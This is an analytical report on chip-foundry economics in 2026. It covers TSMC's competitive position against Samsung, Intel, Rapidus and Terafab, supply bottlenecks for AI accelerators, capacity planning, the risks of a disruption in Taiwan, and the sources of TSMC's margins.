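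ASML sells to TSMC, Samsung and Intel, so its monopoly does not explain why TSMC is ahead of the other two. Intel was the first to install High-NA EUV, a newer version that prints finer detail. TSMC plans to wait until 2030, when Wei, its chief executive, expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for volume production. If Wei is right, skill at making good chips on older machines matters more than owning the newest one.

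ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, and export controls prevent it from selling them to China, which holds back SMIC. Its monopoly can also slow a newcomer that is allowed to buy them. TSMC's finance chief told analysts in October that chipmaking equipment was in short supply and that TSMC had been planning capacity with its suppliers well in advance. A company placing its first order has to compete for machines with TSMC, which spends more than $60 billion a year.

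### A natural monopoly or a long lead

In a natural monopoly, one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Development costs push chip fabrication toward natural monopoly, since a second foundry has to repeat the first one's research. But this duplication adds little to the cost of each wafer when the market is large. If customers needed 200,000 wafers a month for five years, a single foundry would have to recover about $830 per wafer to pay for a $10 billion node. Two foundries that split the orders equally would each have to recover about $1,670. The difference is less than 5 per cent of the price of an $18,000 wafer.

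The fabs themselves also don't give a single owner an advantage. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that TSMC has nearly 20 plants under construction. If one very large plant were much cheaper to run than several, TSMC would have less reason to build so many.

Learning is the best remaining argument for a natural monopoly, and its strength depends on how much of what a foundry learns at one node helps with the next. Irwin and Klenow found that little carried over between generations of memory chips. If the same is true of logic chips, rivals get a new chance to catch up every few years. Intel's history partly supports this view. It led the industry for decades, with large volumes and ample money, until its 10 nm process arrived years late and TSMC overtook it.

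TSMC's position looks more like a long lead than a natural monopoly, but each successful node helps extend it. Wei said in October that more customers were involved in developing A14 than had been for N2 at the same stage. Those customers will have working designs for A14 before they know how good the alternatives are.

### The challengers

The table compares the four main attempts to enter or catch up. The analysts' yield estimates are Vinh's, from the summer. *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) reports the yield figure from Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. The figure for Intel's loss adds LaPedus's total to the middle of 2026 and the $1.9 billion that *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) reports for the third quarter. The figure for Samsung's loss is from *Samsung Foundry could finally return to profit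 after four years* (Farooqui, 2026).

| Challenger | Latest yield | Losses | State support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, 2 nm | 50–60% (analyst) | Billions of dollars a year since 2022 | US grant of up to $4.7 billion for its Texas site |
| Intel, 18A | 85% (analyst, summer); 70% (Tan, November) | About $30 billion since the start of 2024 | $8.9 billion from the US government in 2025 for a stake of about 10% |
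| Rapidus, 2 nm | No volume production yet | Still in development, with little revenue | About ¥2.9 trillion ($19 billion) planned by Japan as of late 2025 |
| Terafab | No volume production yet | Still in development | $30 million Texas grant and a county tax abatement |

**Samsung** has the longest list of prospective customers. Its firmest deal is a $16.5 billion contract to make Tesla's AI6 chip. *Samsung foundry to double 2nm design wins in 2026 on Broadcom talks* (Chen, 2026) reported that in July Samsung expected to more than double its 2 nm project wins this year and was in talks with Broadcom. On 2 December, *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee, 2026) reported that Amazon and Google were also considering Samsung because TSMC's 2 nm capacity was full.

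Most of this interest has not yet led to orders. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, Qualcomm deepen 2nm talks as pricing and yield hurdles persist* that the two companies had still not settled price or yield in September. Liang (2026) argues in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* that much depends on whether Samsung's new fab in Taylor, Texas, can reach competitive yields in time for Tesla's AI5 chip.

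Samsung's finances are improving for reasons that have little to do with 2 nm. Wang expected its fabs to be almost full in the second half of 2026 (*Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle*, 2026), and Farooqui reported a forecast that the business would return to profit in the third quarter. Counterpoint Research attributes part of the growth to older 4 nm and 5 nm processes, including demand for the logic dies at the base of HBM stacks.

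Intel's process is more competitive than its outside sales suggest. Hsiao reports that Intel has cut the cost of 18A by 40 per cent. The foundry unit's loss shrank from 44 per cent of its sales in the first quarter of 2026 to about 28 per cent in the third, although most of those sales are still to Intel itself. Tan's yield figure is hard to reconcile with Vinh's because it is both later and lower. Tan did not specify which measure of yield he meant, and the two figures may refer to different products.

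In November, Tan announced the first outside customer for 18A without naming it. Pushkar Ranade, Intel's technology chief, said the customer would use 18A-P, which is in risk production, when a foundry makes small batches to prove a process. Stan points out that the Japanese designer Socionext had already announced in August that it planned to use 18A-P, and Intel has not explained how the new deal differs. Reports that Apple will use it remain unconfirmed.

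In *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*, Blackwood (2026) found no new high-volume outside customer for the 14A process in the company's October results. Tan once warned that Intel would leave contract manufacturing if it could not find an outside buyer for 14A, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon’s Terafab Is Moving at “Light Speed”* (2026). The warning gave each customer a reason to wait for another to commit first. A share sale that raised $23 billion should make an exit less likely.

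Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, is attempting something harder because it has no earlier node to build on and no other business to support it. It licensed 2 nm technology from IBM, produced its first prototype transistors in 2025 and aims to start volume production in 2027. The chip designer Tenstorrent is an early partner. Rapidus plans to process wafers one at a time at every step, which should give its engineers data sooner than batch processing would. This could partly make up for low volume, but the company has yet to show that the approach works at scale.

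Terafab would not need to find outside customers, because Tesla and SpaceX would buy its chips. Elon Musk's companies also have a strong motive to build it. *Taiwan Semiconductor Wants In on SpaceX's Terafab* (Duprey, 2026) quotes Musk as expecting "a very small percentage" of Nvidia's GPUs next year.

The cost of SpaceX's planned chip plant in Texas is uncertain. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Flags at Least $55 Billion Investment in Chip Plant* (2026) gives a minimum of $55 billion, rising to $119 billion if SpaceX completes later phases, while TechRepublic's *Elon Musk’s Texas Chip Plant Could Cost $119B, Filings Show* reports that the estimate in March was only about $20 billion. The $16.8 billion figure in Hong's *Everything’s bigger in Texas* (2026) probably covers less of the project. Musk eventually wants to make enough chips each year to use a terawatt of power, and SemiWiki cites an estimate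 by the brokerage Bernstein that this would cost between $5 trillion and $13 trillion.

Terafab could not get a manufacturing process with money alone. Intel joined the project in April, and Tesla plans to use Intel's 14A process there. A smaller research fab in Austin, costing about $3 billion, will handle a few thousand wafers a month. Musk intends to start with standard equipment, modify it to work faster, and build custom machines wherever production slows down. An analyst in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) expects the project to take five to ten years.

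Wei's condition that TSMC run any shared plant conflicts with Musk's plan. Musk had written earlier in October that his companies would build and run the fab themselves, and that TSMC could at most sublease part of it. *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기* (박, 2026) reports a fear in the industry that a customer so closely involved in equipment and processes could learn enough to become a competitor. Wei did not give this as his reason, though it would explain why TSMC is more flexible about ownership than about operation. By early November Musk may have been softening. *Musk könnte TSMC laut Digitimes doch die Terafab betreiben lassen* (Seyfferth, 2026) relays a report that he might let TSMC build and operate the plant after all.

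### Whether the rivals are close enough to restrain TSMC

A rival can restrain TSMC's prices without winning many orders, as long as customers can credibly threaten to leave. Arguably, they now can. Vinh puts Intel's 18A yield only five points below the 90 per cent estimated for TSMC's N2, and both Intel and Samsung had 2 nm products on sale before TSMC. TSMC also seems to take the threat seriously. It normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target, but it is now building three more fabs for N3.

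The yield comparison is less reassuring for a designer of large accelerators. Under the simple formula, the yield of an 8 square centimetre die is the yield of a 1 square centimetre die raised to the eighth power. If Vinh's estimates all referred to a 1 square centimetre die, the larger die would yield about 43 per cent at TSMC, 27 per cent at Intel and less than 2 per cent at Samsung. Tan's figure of 70 per cent would give Intel about 6 per cent. The actual die sizes are not public, and spare circuits would raise all these yields, but a small difference in yield on small chips can still mean a very large one on accelerators.

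TSMC also shows little sign of restraining its prices. TrendForce reported early in 2026 that TSMC would charge about 50 per cent more for a 2 nm (N2) wafer than for a 3 nm one, with no discounts planned. Much of its rivals' new business comes from customers that TSMC has no room for, and some of it could return when TSMC more than doubles its annual N2 capacity in 2027. That business is still small compared with TSMC's. Samsung's entire AI6 contract is worth about four weeks of TSMC's expected revenue this quarter.

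The two views partly concern different chips and different dates. Phone and laptop designers already have alternatives to TSMC that are good enough to help them negotiate. For large accelerators, rivals will probably have their best chance with the generation due in 2028, when TSMC plans to produce A14 in volume and analysts expect Intel to do the same with 14A. Customers have to choose a foundry well before then, so any competitive pressure on TSMC should affect the prices and capacity guarantees it offers for A14 before it affects market shares.

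## Whether fabrication is what limits the supply of AI compute

If TSMC doubled its wafer output tomorrow, the supply of AI compute might hardly change. Each accelerator also needs memory, packaging, and space and electricity in a data centre, and surplus processors would sit in storage until these were available. TSMC's market share shows how much buyers depend on it, but they may be short of compute for other reasons.

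### The scarcest input sets the total

In the short run, an accelerator's design fixes how much of each input it needs. The number of accelerators that can start work in a month is therefore the smallest of the numbers that each input allows:

N = min(W × w, P × p, M ÷ m, E ÷ e)

W is the number of processor wafers, and w is the number of accelerators each wafer can supply with processors. P is the number of packaging wafers, and p is the number of accelerators that fit on each. M is the number of HBM stacks, and m is the number in each accelerator. E is the newly available electric power, and e is the power each accelerator needs, including its share of the cooling. The input that supports the fewest accelerators is the bottleneck.

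The figures in this example are invented.

| Input | Monthly supply | Accelerators per unit | Accelerators it allows |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Processor wafers | 20,000 wafers | 25 per wafer | 500,000 |
| Advanced packaging | 25,000 wafers | 16 per wafer | 400,000 |
| HBM | 3.6 million stacks | 1 per 8 stacks | 450,000 |
| Powered data-centre space | 900 megawatts | 1 per 1.5 kilowatts | 600,000 |

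Packaging limits output to 400,000. If packaging capacity grows by 25 per cent, output rises by only 12.5 per cent, to 450,000, because memory runs out. If memory makers then expand capacity by a fifth, output reaches 500,000, the most that either wafers or packaging can support. Raising output further would require more of both.

The shadow price of an input is the amount that one more unit would add to the total value of output. Suppose the industry gains $20,000 from each extra accelerator after paying for everything except packaging. At the start of the example, one more packaging wafer allows 16 more accelerators, so its shadow price is $320,000, whatever TSMC charges for it. A processor wafer costs thousands of dollars to make, but its shadow price is zero because packaging is the bottleneck. After 3,125 extra packaging wafers, memory becomes the bottleneck and the shadow price of packaging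 also falls to zero.

Market prices are a poor guide to shadow prices if some sellers charge less than buyers would pay. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) reports that memory prices rose sixfold in a year, while TSMC's prices hardly moved. Memory could have been that much scarcer than wafers, or TSMC could have kept its prices well below what its customers would have paid, as the same analysts believe. In the second case, wafers were scarcer than their price suggests.

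### How the shortage has moved since 2023

The table shows which input well-placed observers called scarce on each date. TSMC's statements for October 2025 come from a summary in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, and those for January 2026 from StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. The July entry is from the transcript of TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and the October 2026 entry is from 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*.

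| Date | Scarce input | Who described it that way |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Advanced packaging | Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman |
| 2024 | Electricity | Nishball and colleagues, looking back |
| October 2025 | Wafers and packaging | TSMC |
| January 2026 | Wafers | TSMC |
| May 2026 | Memory | Nishball and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Packaging | C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive |
| October 2026 | Leading-edge wafers, with chipmaking equipment also tight | TSMC |

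Liu said directly that the shortage was of CoWoS capacity rather than of AI chips, and that TSMC could meet about 80 per cent of its customers' needs. The evidence for the 2024 entry is weaker. Nishball and colleagues infer it partly from the share prices of the power company Vistra and the turbine maker GE Vernova, which more than doubled that year. Those prices reflect what investors expected to run short, which may differ from what was holding up deliveries.

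The observers named three different inputs in the first seven months of 2026. They may simply have disagreed, but the pattern also resembles the last stage of the example above, where several inputs run out at nearly the same output.

### The candidates in 2026

**Leading-edge wafers.** In May, Nishball and colleagues expected TSMC to use more than 100 per cent of its N3 capacity in the second half of the year, which means running the fabs beyond their planned output. In late November, *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported that advanced manufacturing capacity was still short of demand.

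A shortage of wafers for accelerators results partly from decisions about how to allocate wafers, though, because other chips use the same nodes. Smartphones brought in 21 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter. AI also creates demand for other kinds of chip. Software agents, for example, do much of their work on central processors (CPUs), and Wei said in July that TSMC was working with customers to balance wafer supply between CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators.

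Wei told analysts on the same call that advanced packaging was so tight that "now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed a competing Intel technology, EMIB-T, because it would help customers use more of TSMC's wafers. His welcome is more persuasive than a general statement about strong demand, because a company has little reason to welcome a competitor. Extra packaging from Intel would help TSMC sell wafers only if some customers had more processors than they could package. Wei added that chip-testing machines were also in short supply.

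TSMC's capacity targets allow a rough check on this. According to Zeng, they are 165,000 wafers a month at 3 nm and 125,000 for CoWoS packaging. The largest packages TSMC makes in volume are five times the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, according to 张, and about 12 of them fit on a wafer. At that size, 125,000 CoWoS wafers would carry 1.5 million accelerators a month. If each accelerator had two large dies and each 3 nm wafer produced 40 usable dies, those accelerators would need 75,000 wafers a month at 3 nm, less than half the target.

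On those assumptions, packaging would run out long before 3 nm wafers if accelerators had first claim on the fabs, but phone makers and CPU designers have placed orders too. Smaller packages would increase the number of 3 nm wafers needed, because more accelerators would fit on each CoWoS wafer, and so would a lower yield. Some accelerators still use older nodes, which would reduce the number needed.

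**Memory.** HBM and ordinary memory both consist of DRAM, the standard type of working memory, so memory makers can move some production from one to the other. A shortage of either therefore spreads to both. An AI server needs both kinds, with HBM beside the accelerator and cheaper DRAM elsewhere on the board. Nishball and colleagues estimated in May that DRAM fabs were running at above 90 per cent of capacity, and called memory the tightest constraint in the supply chain. Nvidia's new Rubin systems add to demand because they contain much more memory than the previous generation.

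A figure above 90 per cent shows that memory makers have little spare capacity, but not that memory is scarcer than N3 wafers. The price rise is better evidence, though imperfect, because memory makers raise prices in a shortage more readily than TSMC does.

Akimitsu reports that a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two in 2008. Projects totalling about 2,600 gigawatts are waiting. New transmission lines can take four to eight years. Data centres used 4.4 per cent of US electricity in 2023, and projections for 2028 range from 6.7 to 12 per cent.

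These figures count power plants waiting to connect, so they don't show whether finished accelerators are waiting for power. A cloud provider may have secured its supply years ago or install its own generators. StatementDog reports that TSMC's management said in January that the main cloud providers had planned their power five or six years earlier. TSMC has since sent its own teams to check construction and power at data centres in the United States, and 张 reports that the feedback so far is good.

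If electricity were the bottleneck, chips would pile up in warehouses. Wei said in July that TSMC was checking data-centre buildings, racks and locations to make sure this did not happen. The checks focus on TSMC's large customers and their customers, so they could miss a smaller company that has chips but no power. Even so, the checks are evidence that electricity was not limiting total accelerator sales in 2026. Electricity may become the bottleneck again, because a foundry can add an N3 fab much faster than a utility can connect a new power plant.

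A shortage of EUV lithography machines slows the growth of wafer capacity but does not reduce current output, because existing fabs already have their machines. In July, TSMC did not foresee any bottleneck in its expansion plans, but by October equipment was in short supply. An analyst on the July call mentioned that ASML had just announced plans to expand EUV capacity for 2028, which would do little to help equip fabs in 2027.

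Accelerators normally lose value as better ones appear. Yet Nishball and colleagues found that the price of renting an H100, an Nvidia GPU launched in 2022, on a one-year contract had risen 40 per cent since October 2025. Buyers were evidently short of usable compute, though the price rise doesn't show which input caused the shortage.

Fabrication, broadly defined to include packaging, was probably one of two bottlenecks in 2026, and memory was the other. Wei was reluctant to put all the blame on TSMC, saying in June, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Chen (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain*, summarised his remarks that week as describing bottlenecks in power, chip capacity, equipment and upstream suppliers. These shortages can all exist at once because some are in different places and at different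 stages, but at any given moment, relieving most of them would not produce any more accelerators.

### How large the gap is

Nobody outside TSMC knows how much more its customers would buy if it could make more. In July an analyst said that he and his colleagues had assumed demand at 3 nm and below exceeded supply by 30 to 50 per cent, and asked whether the true figure was much larger. Wei said only that the gap was "very big".

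In October he said that the gap was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers were asking for more even as TSMC expanded (reported by 郑). TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. According to 박, it said that demand exceeded supply even after allowing for cloud providers' finances, data centre construction and the availability of power. TSMC had good reason to sound confident, because Asian chip shares were falling sharply that day over doubts about AI spending, but its large capital budget suggests that it believed what it said.

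To illustrate Wei's uncertainty, suppose demand is 40 per cent above supply. If supply grows by 30 per cent a year and demand by 20 per cent, the gap closes in a little over four years. If demand also grows by 30 per cent, the gap never closes. A moderate change in forecasts for AI spending can therefore change whether the shortage is expected to be temporary or permanent.

Customers' orders also overstate what they need. A company that expects to receive only part of its order has a reason to ask for more. And if an AI developer needs 100,000 accelerators and three cloud providers each hope to win the contract, they may order 300,000 between them. Wei said he believed each of his customers individually, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore makes its own forecast, which is lower than its customers' combined requests.

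The size of the shortage also depends on price. If wafers cost twice as much, some buyers would drop out and the measured shortage would shrink without any change in supply. A shortage at TSMC's current prices shows that it has not raised them enough to balance supply and demand, but not how much extra capacity would pay for itself.

### Why a foundry builds less than its customers want

A foundry has to choose the size of a fab long before it knows how much the fab will sell. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before the first customer arrives. The seller misses some profit by buying too few papers and loses the cost of the unsold ones by buying too many.

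Take the $18,000 wafer from earlier examples and assume that it costs the foundry $6,300, for a margin of 65 per cent. Capacity for one more wafer earns $11,700 if a customer wants it and loses $6,300 if nobody does. The foundry should keep adding capacity until the chance of selling the last wafer is just high enough to cover the risk:

probability that demand is no greater than capacity = 11,700 ÷ (11,700 + 6,300) = 65%

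A foundry builds enough capacity to cover demand with a probability equal to its margin. If its margin is 65 per cent, it builds to the level that it expects demand to stay below 65 per cent of the time.

The companies further along the chain also earn money from that wafer. Suppose it brings in $63,000 for the whole chain after the cost of memory, packaging, data centres and everything except the wafer itself. If a single company owned the chain, an extra wafer would earn it $56,700 in a good year and lose it the same $6,300 in a bad one, so it would build enough capacity to meet the 90th percentile of demand.

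If the foundry expects monthly demand to be normally distributed with a mean of 100,000 wafers and a standard deviation of 30,000, it builds capacity for about 112,000. The single owner would build for about 138,000, nearly a quarter more. The foundry has reason to be cautious because it bears the whole loss if demand fails, while most of the gain from meeting high demand goes to chip designers, cloud providers and AI developers. Customers can change this by sharing the risk, for example by paying in advance or committing to purchases.

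Gross margin is only an approximation for this purpose. Part of the $6,300 pays for materials, energy and other things that a foundry doesn't buy when the fab is idle. If these came to $2,300, only $4,000 would be at risk, and the foundry would build to the 75th percentile. But investors also expect a return on the money tied up in the fab. Adding $2,000 a wafer for that return would bring the target back down to about the 62nd percentile.

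This argument only partly explains the shortage. A foundry that builds to the 65th percentile of forecast demand builds more than it expects to sell, so under the model its customers should face a shortage about one year in three. TSMC's customers have faced one for most of the period since 2023, so its forecasts must also have been too low or taken too long to affect supply. As the AI boom began, TSMC's capital spending fell from about $36 billion in 2022 to about $30 billion in each of the next two years because demand for phones and computers was weak.

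Customers may also think capacity is short when TSMC thinks it is being prudent. If customers ask for 160,000 wafers a month and TSMC expects to sell 100,000, a fab that can make 112,000 would be 48,000 short of what customers requested, even though it exceeds TSMC's expected sales by 12,000.

TSMC has some incentives to build more. A fab lasts for many years, and in a growing market a machine that is idle this year may be in use next year, so building too early costs less than the newsvendor formula assumes. TSMC can also convert much of its equipment from one node to another. And a long shortage gives customers time to prepare designs for Samsung and Intel. When an analyst raised this risk in July, Wei replied that TSMC considered the competition every time it planned capacity.

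Market power, however, gives a large foundry a reason to build less. If its fabs sat idle, it might have to cut prices for all its customers, not only for those using the new capacity, so it has more to lose from a glut than a small competitor. But Wei's stated reluctance to exploit the shortage and the scale of TSMC's building programme make it hard to argue that the company is deliberately keeping supply short to raise prices.

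### How fast spending turns into wafers

TSMC began the year planning to spend between $52 billion and $56 billion on plants and equipment. In July it raised this to between $60 billion and $64 billion, more than twice what it spent in 2024. Wei said the increase was due mainly to stronger demand and secondly to higher equipment prices, so some of the extra spending will not add capacity.

TSMC says that about 70 to 80 per cent of its budget is for advanced manufacturing processes and 10 to 20 per cent is for packaging, testing, mask making and other items. Wei said the company moves money between wafer production and packaging as bottlenecks appear. Because packaging takes a much smaller part of the budget, TSMC can probably relieve a packaging shortage more cheaply than a wafer shortage.

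TSMC could absorb the loss from a bad forecast, though it would be large. If $62 billion of new assets lasted five years and stood idle, depreciation would cost about $12.4 billion a year, or about 7 per cent of TSMC's expected revenue for 2026. Its gross margin would fall from about 66 per cent to about 59 per cent, before counting any fall in other sales. TSMC can clearly take more risk than companies like Intel, whose foundry already loses money.

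张 reports that Goldman Sachs expects TSMC's capital spending to be $85 billion in 2027 and UBS expects $90 billion, while the average forecast in a Bloomberg survey is $75 billion. 张 also counts nearly 25 projects under construction worldwide, although in the transcript printed with the article, Wei says nearly 20 plants.

Wei said in July that developing a new technology, preparing the capacity and reaching high-volume production takes more than five years. For A14, he said five to seven. Adding a fab for an existing process takes much less time. The extra N3 fab in Tainan that TSMC announced in October 2026 should start volume production in the first half of 2028, less than two years after the announcement.

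Even that is a long time for AI companies, whose needs can change within months. Until new fabs open, TSMC can increase output only by running its existing fabs more efficiently and by moving equipment and orders between nodes.

The planned growth is fast by the industry's standards. 박 reports that TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid to high single-digit percentage each year. An analyst on the July call recalled that, at an event earlier in 2026, TSMC had shown capacity for the 2 nm family growing by about 70 per cent a year from 2026 to 2028, which would nearly triple it. Wei said the figure was now higher. But a new node starts from a small base, so its growth rate is a poor guide to how many more accelerators the industry can make.

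### A higher price or no chips at all

Akimitsu uses a standard result from economics to argue that lost supply is more dangerous than a higher price. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a small percentage rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ times that percentage. This also holds for large increases if the manufacturer cannot change how much of the input it uses.

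Each further step toward the final customer reduces the effect. Suppose that a foundry's work makes up 5 per cent of an accelerator's price, accelerators make up half the cost of a data centre, and computing power makes up 70 per cent of an AI developer's costs. The foundry's share of the developer's costs is then:

0.05 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.75%

If the foundry doubled its price and every company passed on exactly the increase it had paid, the developer's costs would rise by 1.75 per cent. Akimitsu applies the argument mainly to minerals such as gallium, which make up an even smaller part of a chip's cost.

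The rule does not protect buyers from every concentrated supplier. Memory, for example, takes up a larger share of a server's cost. If memory starts at 10 per cent of the cost and its price rises sixfold, the server costs 50 per cent more and memory accounts for 40 per cent of the total. Nishball and colleagues already describe memory as the main driver of system cost for Rubin.

A shortage is the middle case between higher prices and no supply, and it best describes 2026. When an input is short, the final product can become much more expensive even if the supplier charges no more than before. Suppose that a price rise of 1 per cent reduces demand for computing power by half a per cent. If a shortage cuts supply by 20 per cent, the price has to rise by about 56 per cent before demand matches supply, regardless of what a wafer costs.

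Research on natural disasters supports Akimitsu's emphasis on lost supply. Akimitsu cites a 2016 paper by Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat, who found that when a disaster hit a supplier, its customers also suffered large losses. These losses were concentrated among customers whose inputs were specialised and hard to replace. Leading-edge processors are about as specialised and hard to replace as any industrial product.

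### What an interruption in Taiwan would do

A short interruption would do little lasting damage. After the strong earthquake of April 2024, TSMC had more than 70 per cent of its fab equipment running again within ten hours, and it estimated its losses at about NT$3 billion, or less than $100 million. A war, a blockade or the destruction of several fabs would do more lasting damage, because no other company has the capacity to take over TSMC's production.

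If deliveries of new accelerators stopped, an AI developer could keep serving customers and training models on the ones it already had, but it would lose its planned growth. Suppose a company runs 100,000 accelerators and expects to add another 100,000 within a year. If deliveries stop and 5,000 of its machines fail, it ends the year with 95,000 instead of 200,000. Companies that were about to expand would suffer most, and the owners of existing data centres could charge much more.

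Inventory would offset the loss only briefly. TSMC held 82 days of inventory at the end of September, but much of it was probably unfinished wafers in its Taiwanese fabs. Wafers made in Arizona would be of limited use while they still had to be packaged in Taiwan.

The best-known estimates of what a disruption in Taiwan would cost the world economy measure different things. The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that if Taiwan's foundries stopped for a year, makers of electronic devices would lose about $490 billion in revenue. Replacing the foundries permanently would take at least three years and $350 billion. In 2022 the research firm Rhodium Group estimated that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, and that companies that depend on Taiwanese chips could lose as much as $1.6 trillion in revenue a year.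 Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war would cost about $10 trillion, or 10 per cent of world output, and a blockade about 5 per cent.

Only the first of these figures isolates the loss of the foundries. It is also the oldest and predates the boom in AI accelerators, so it is probably much too low for today's industry. Revenue also differs from economic output because it counts the same component again each time a company sells it on. The Bloomberg figure includes lost trade and financial turmoil along with missing chips, so it is a poor measure of dependence on TSMC alone. None of the three figures shows how much computing power AI developers would lose.

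Wafers are a small share of an AI developer's costs, so getting them from fabs outside Taiwan looks like a cheap form of protection. If those wafers cost 20 per cent more, and the developer's suppliers passed on exactly that increase, its costs would rise by about 0.35 per cent on the shares assumed above. Keeping spare capacity idle for an emergency would cost more. TSMC would have to build that capacity, while much of the benefit would go to AI developers and cloud providers that do not buy wafers from TSMC.

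## Where the fabricators' margins come from

TSMC keeps about two-thirds of its revenue after paying the direct cost of making chips. Several things could explain this margin, including the cost of its fabs, its skill, the current shortage and the weakness of its rivals. The cause matters to customers because a margin that comes from the shortage should fall when new fabs open, while one that comes from weak rivals could last much longer.

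### TSMC's record

TSMC (2025) reported a gross margin of 59.5 per cent for the third quarter of 2025. TSMC (2026) reported 67.7 per cent for the second quarter of 2026 and 66.4 per cent for the third. The table also lists the reasons that Wendell Huang, TSMC's finance chief, gave analysts on calls including the *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* and the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

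| Quarter | Gross margin | Operating margin | Main reasons for the change in gross margin |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Third, 2025 | 59.5% | 50.6% | Lower costs and fuller fabs, partly offset by the exchange rate and overseas fabs |
| Fourth, 2025 | 62.3% | 54.0% | Lower costs, the exchange rate and fuller fabs |
| First, 2026 | 66.2% | 58.1% | Lower costs, fuller fabs and the exchange rate |
| Second, 2026 | 67.7% | 60.3% | Lower costs and fuller fabs, partly offset by overseas fabs |
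| Third, 2026 | 66.4% | 58.7% | Start of N2 production |
| Fourth, 2026 (forecast) | 65–67% | 56.5–58.5% | N2 and overseas fabs, partly offset by lower costs |

A fuller fab earns a higher margin because most of its costs stay the same whether it is busy or not. The $18,000 wafer described earlier costs $6,300 to make, of which $2,300 pays for materials and energy and $4,000 for the fab itself, so the gross margin is 65 per cent. If a fifth of the fab stood idle, each remaining wafer would have to cover $5,000 of the fab's cost, and the margin would fall to 59 per cent at the same price.

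A new node lowers the margin at first, because depreciation on the machines starts while yields are still improving and the fab makes few wafers. In July TSMC expected N2 to take 3 to 4 percentage points off its gross margin in the second half of the year, so without N2 its third-quarter margin would have been about 70 per cent. The effect wears off slowly. N3 entered volume production in late 2022, but TSMC expected N3's margin to reach the company average only in the second half of 2026. TSMC writes off the full cost of its machines in about five years, and they can go on making chips after that. Huang told analysts that margins on a fully depreciated node are "generally very high".

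A stronger US dollar raises TSMC's gross margin because the company charges mostly in US dollars and pays many of its costs in Taiwan dollars. *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that third-quarter revenue was 41.2 per cent higher than a year earlier in US dollars but 50.9 per cent higher in Taiwan dollars. The US dollar therefore bought nearly 7 per cent more Taiwan dollars than a year earlier. If all of TSMC's costs were in Taiwan dollars, this would account for about 2.6 percentage points of the 6.9-point rise in its gross margin over the year.

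TSMC had raised its prices, but Huang did not list this among the main reasons for any of these changes. A 5 per cent increase on every wafer would have added nearly 2 percentage points to the margin.

TSMC's operating margin rose faster than its gross margin because spending on research, sales and administration grew more slowly than revenue. This spending was 7.8 per cent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 8.9 per cent a year earlier. Net profit is a less reliable guide to the business. In the second quarter it included a gain of NT$63 billion (about $2 billion) on shares in Vanguard, a smaller foundry.

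### What other foundries earn

Most foundries have much lower margins than TSMC. In 2024, when TSMC's gross margin was 56 per cent, UMC's was about 33 per cent, GlobalFoundries' about 25 per cent and SMIC's 18 per cent. UMC and GlobalFoundries make older kinds of chip, which customers can buy from several suppliers. SMIC has to make its most advanced chips without EUV machines, which takes extra steps and lowers yields.

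Intel and Samsung have been losing money on their leading-edge foundries. Both companies buy much the same machines as TSMC, so expensive equipment alone cannot explain TSMC's profits. Customers pay for working chips, regardless of how much the foundry spent on its fab.

### Four sources of a high margin

Economists use "rent" to mean income above what would keep an input in supply. Some of TSMC's profit may not be rent. Once a fab exists, its owner does better to run it than close it as long as wafers sell for more than the cost of materials and energy, which is $2,300 a wafer in the example. But nobody would build a fab without expecting another $4,000 a wafer to cover the cost of the fab and, on the earlier assumption, $2,000 for investors. Economists call this $6,000 a quasi-rent, because it is needed to get a fab built but not to keep it running.

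Better yields can also support a high margin. In the earlier example of a large die, the leader got 27 good dies from a wafer and the laggard got 12. If the laggard needs $9,000 a wafer to break even, it must charge $750 per good die. The leader could then charge up to $20,250 a wafer without exceeding that price per good die, even if both foundries had spare capacity. If each wafer cost the leader $6,300 to make, its gross margin at the maximum price would be 69 per cent.

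A shortage creates a different kind of profit, called a scarcity rent. When every fab is full, prices can rise until enough buyers drop out, and all foundries benefit, including small ones in crowded markets. Finally, a company without close rivals can add a markup even without a shortage, because its customers can't buy a comparable product elsewhere.

| Source of the margin | Evidence that would support it | What would end it |
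|---|---|---|
| Return on money already spent | Profits are just high enough to attract investment in new fabs | An end to demand for new fabs |
| Lower cost and better yield | TSMC charges more per wafer than rivals, but no more per working chip | Rivals' yields catch up |
| Scarcity | Small foundries raise prices too | Capacity catches up with demand |
| Lack of rivals | Prices stay far above cost even when fabs have room | A rival that customers can easily switch to |

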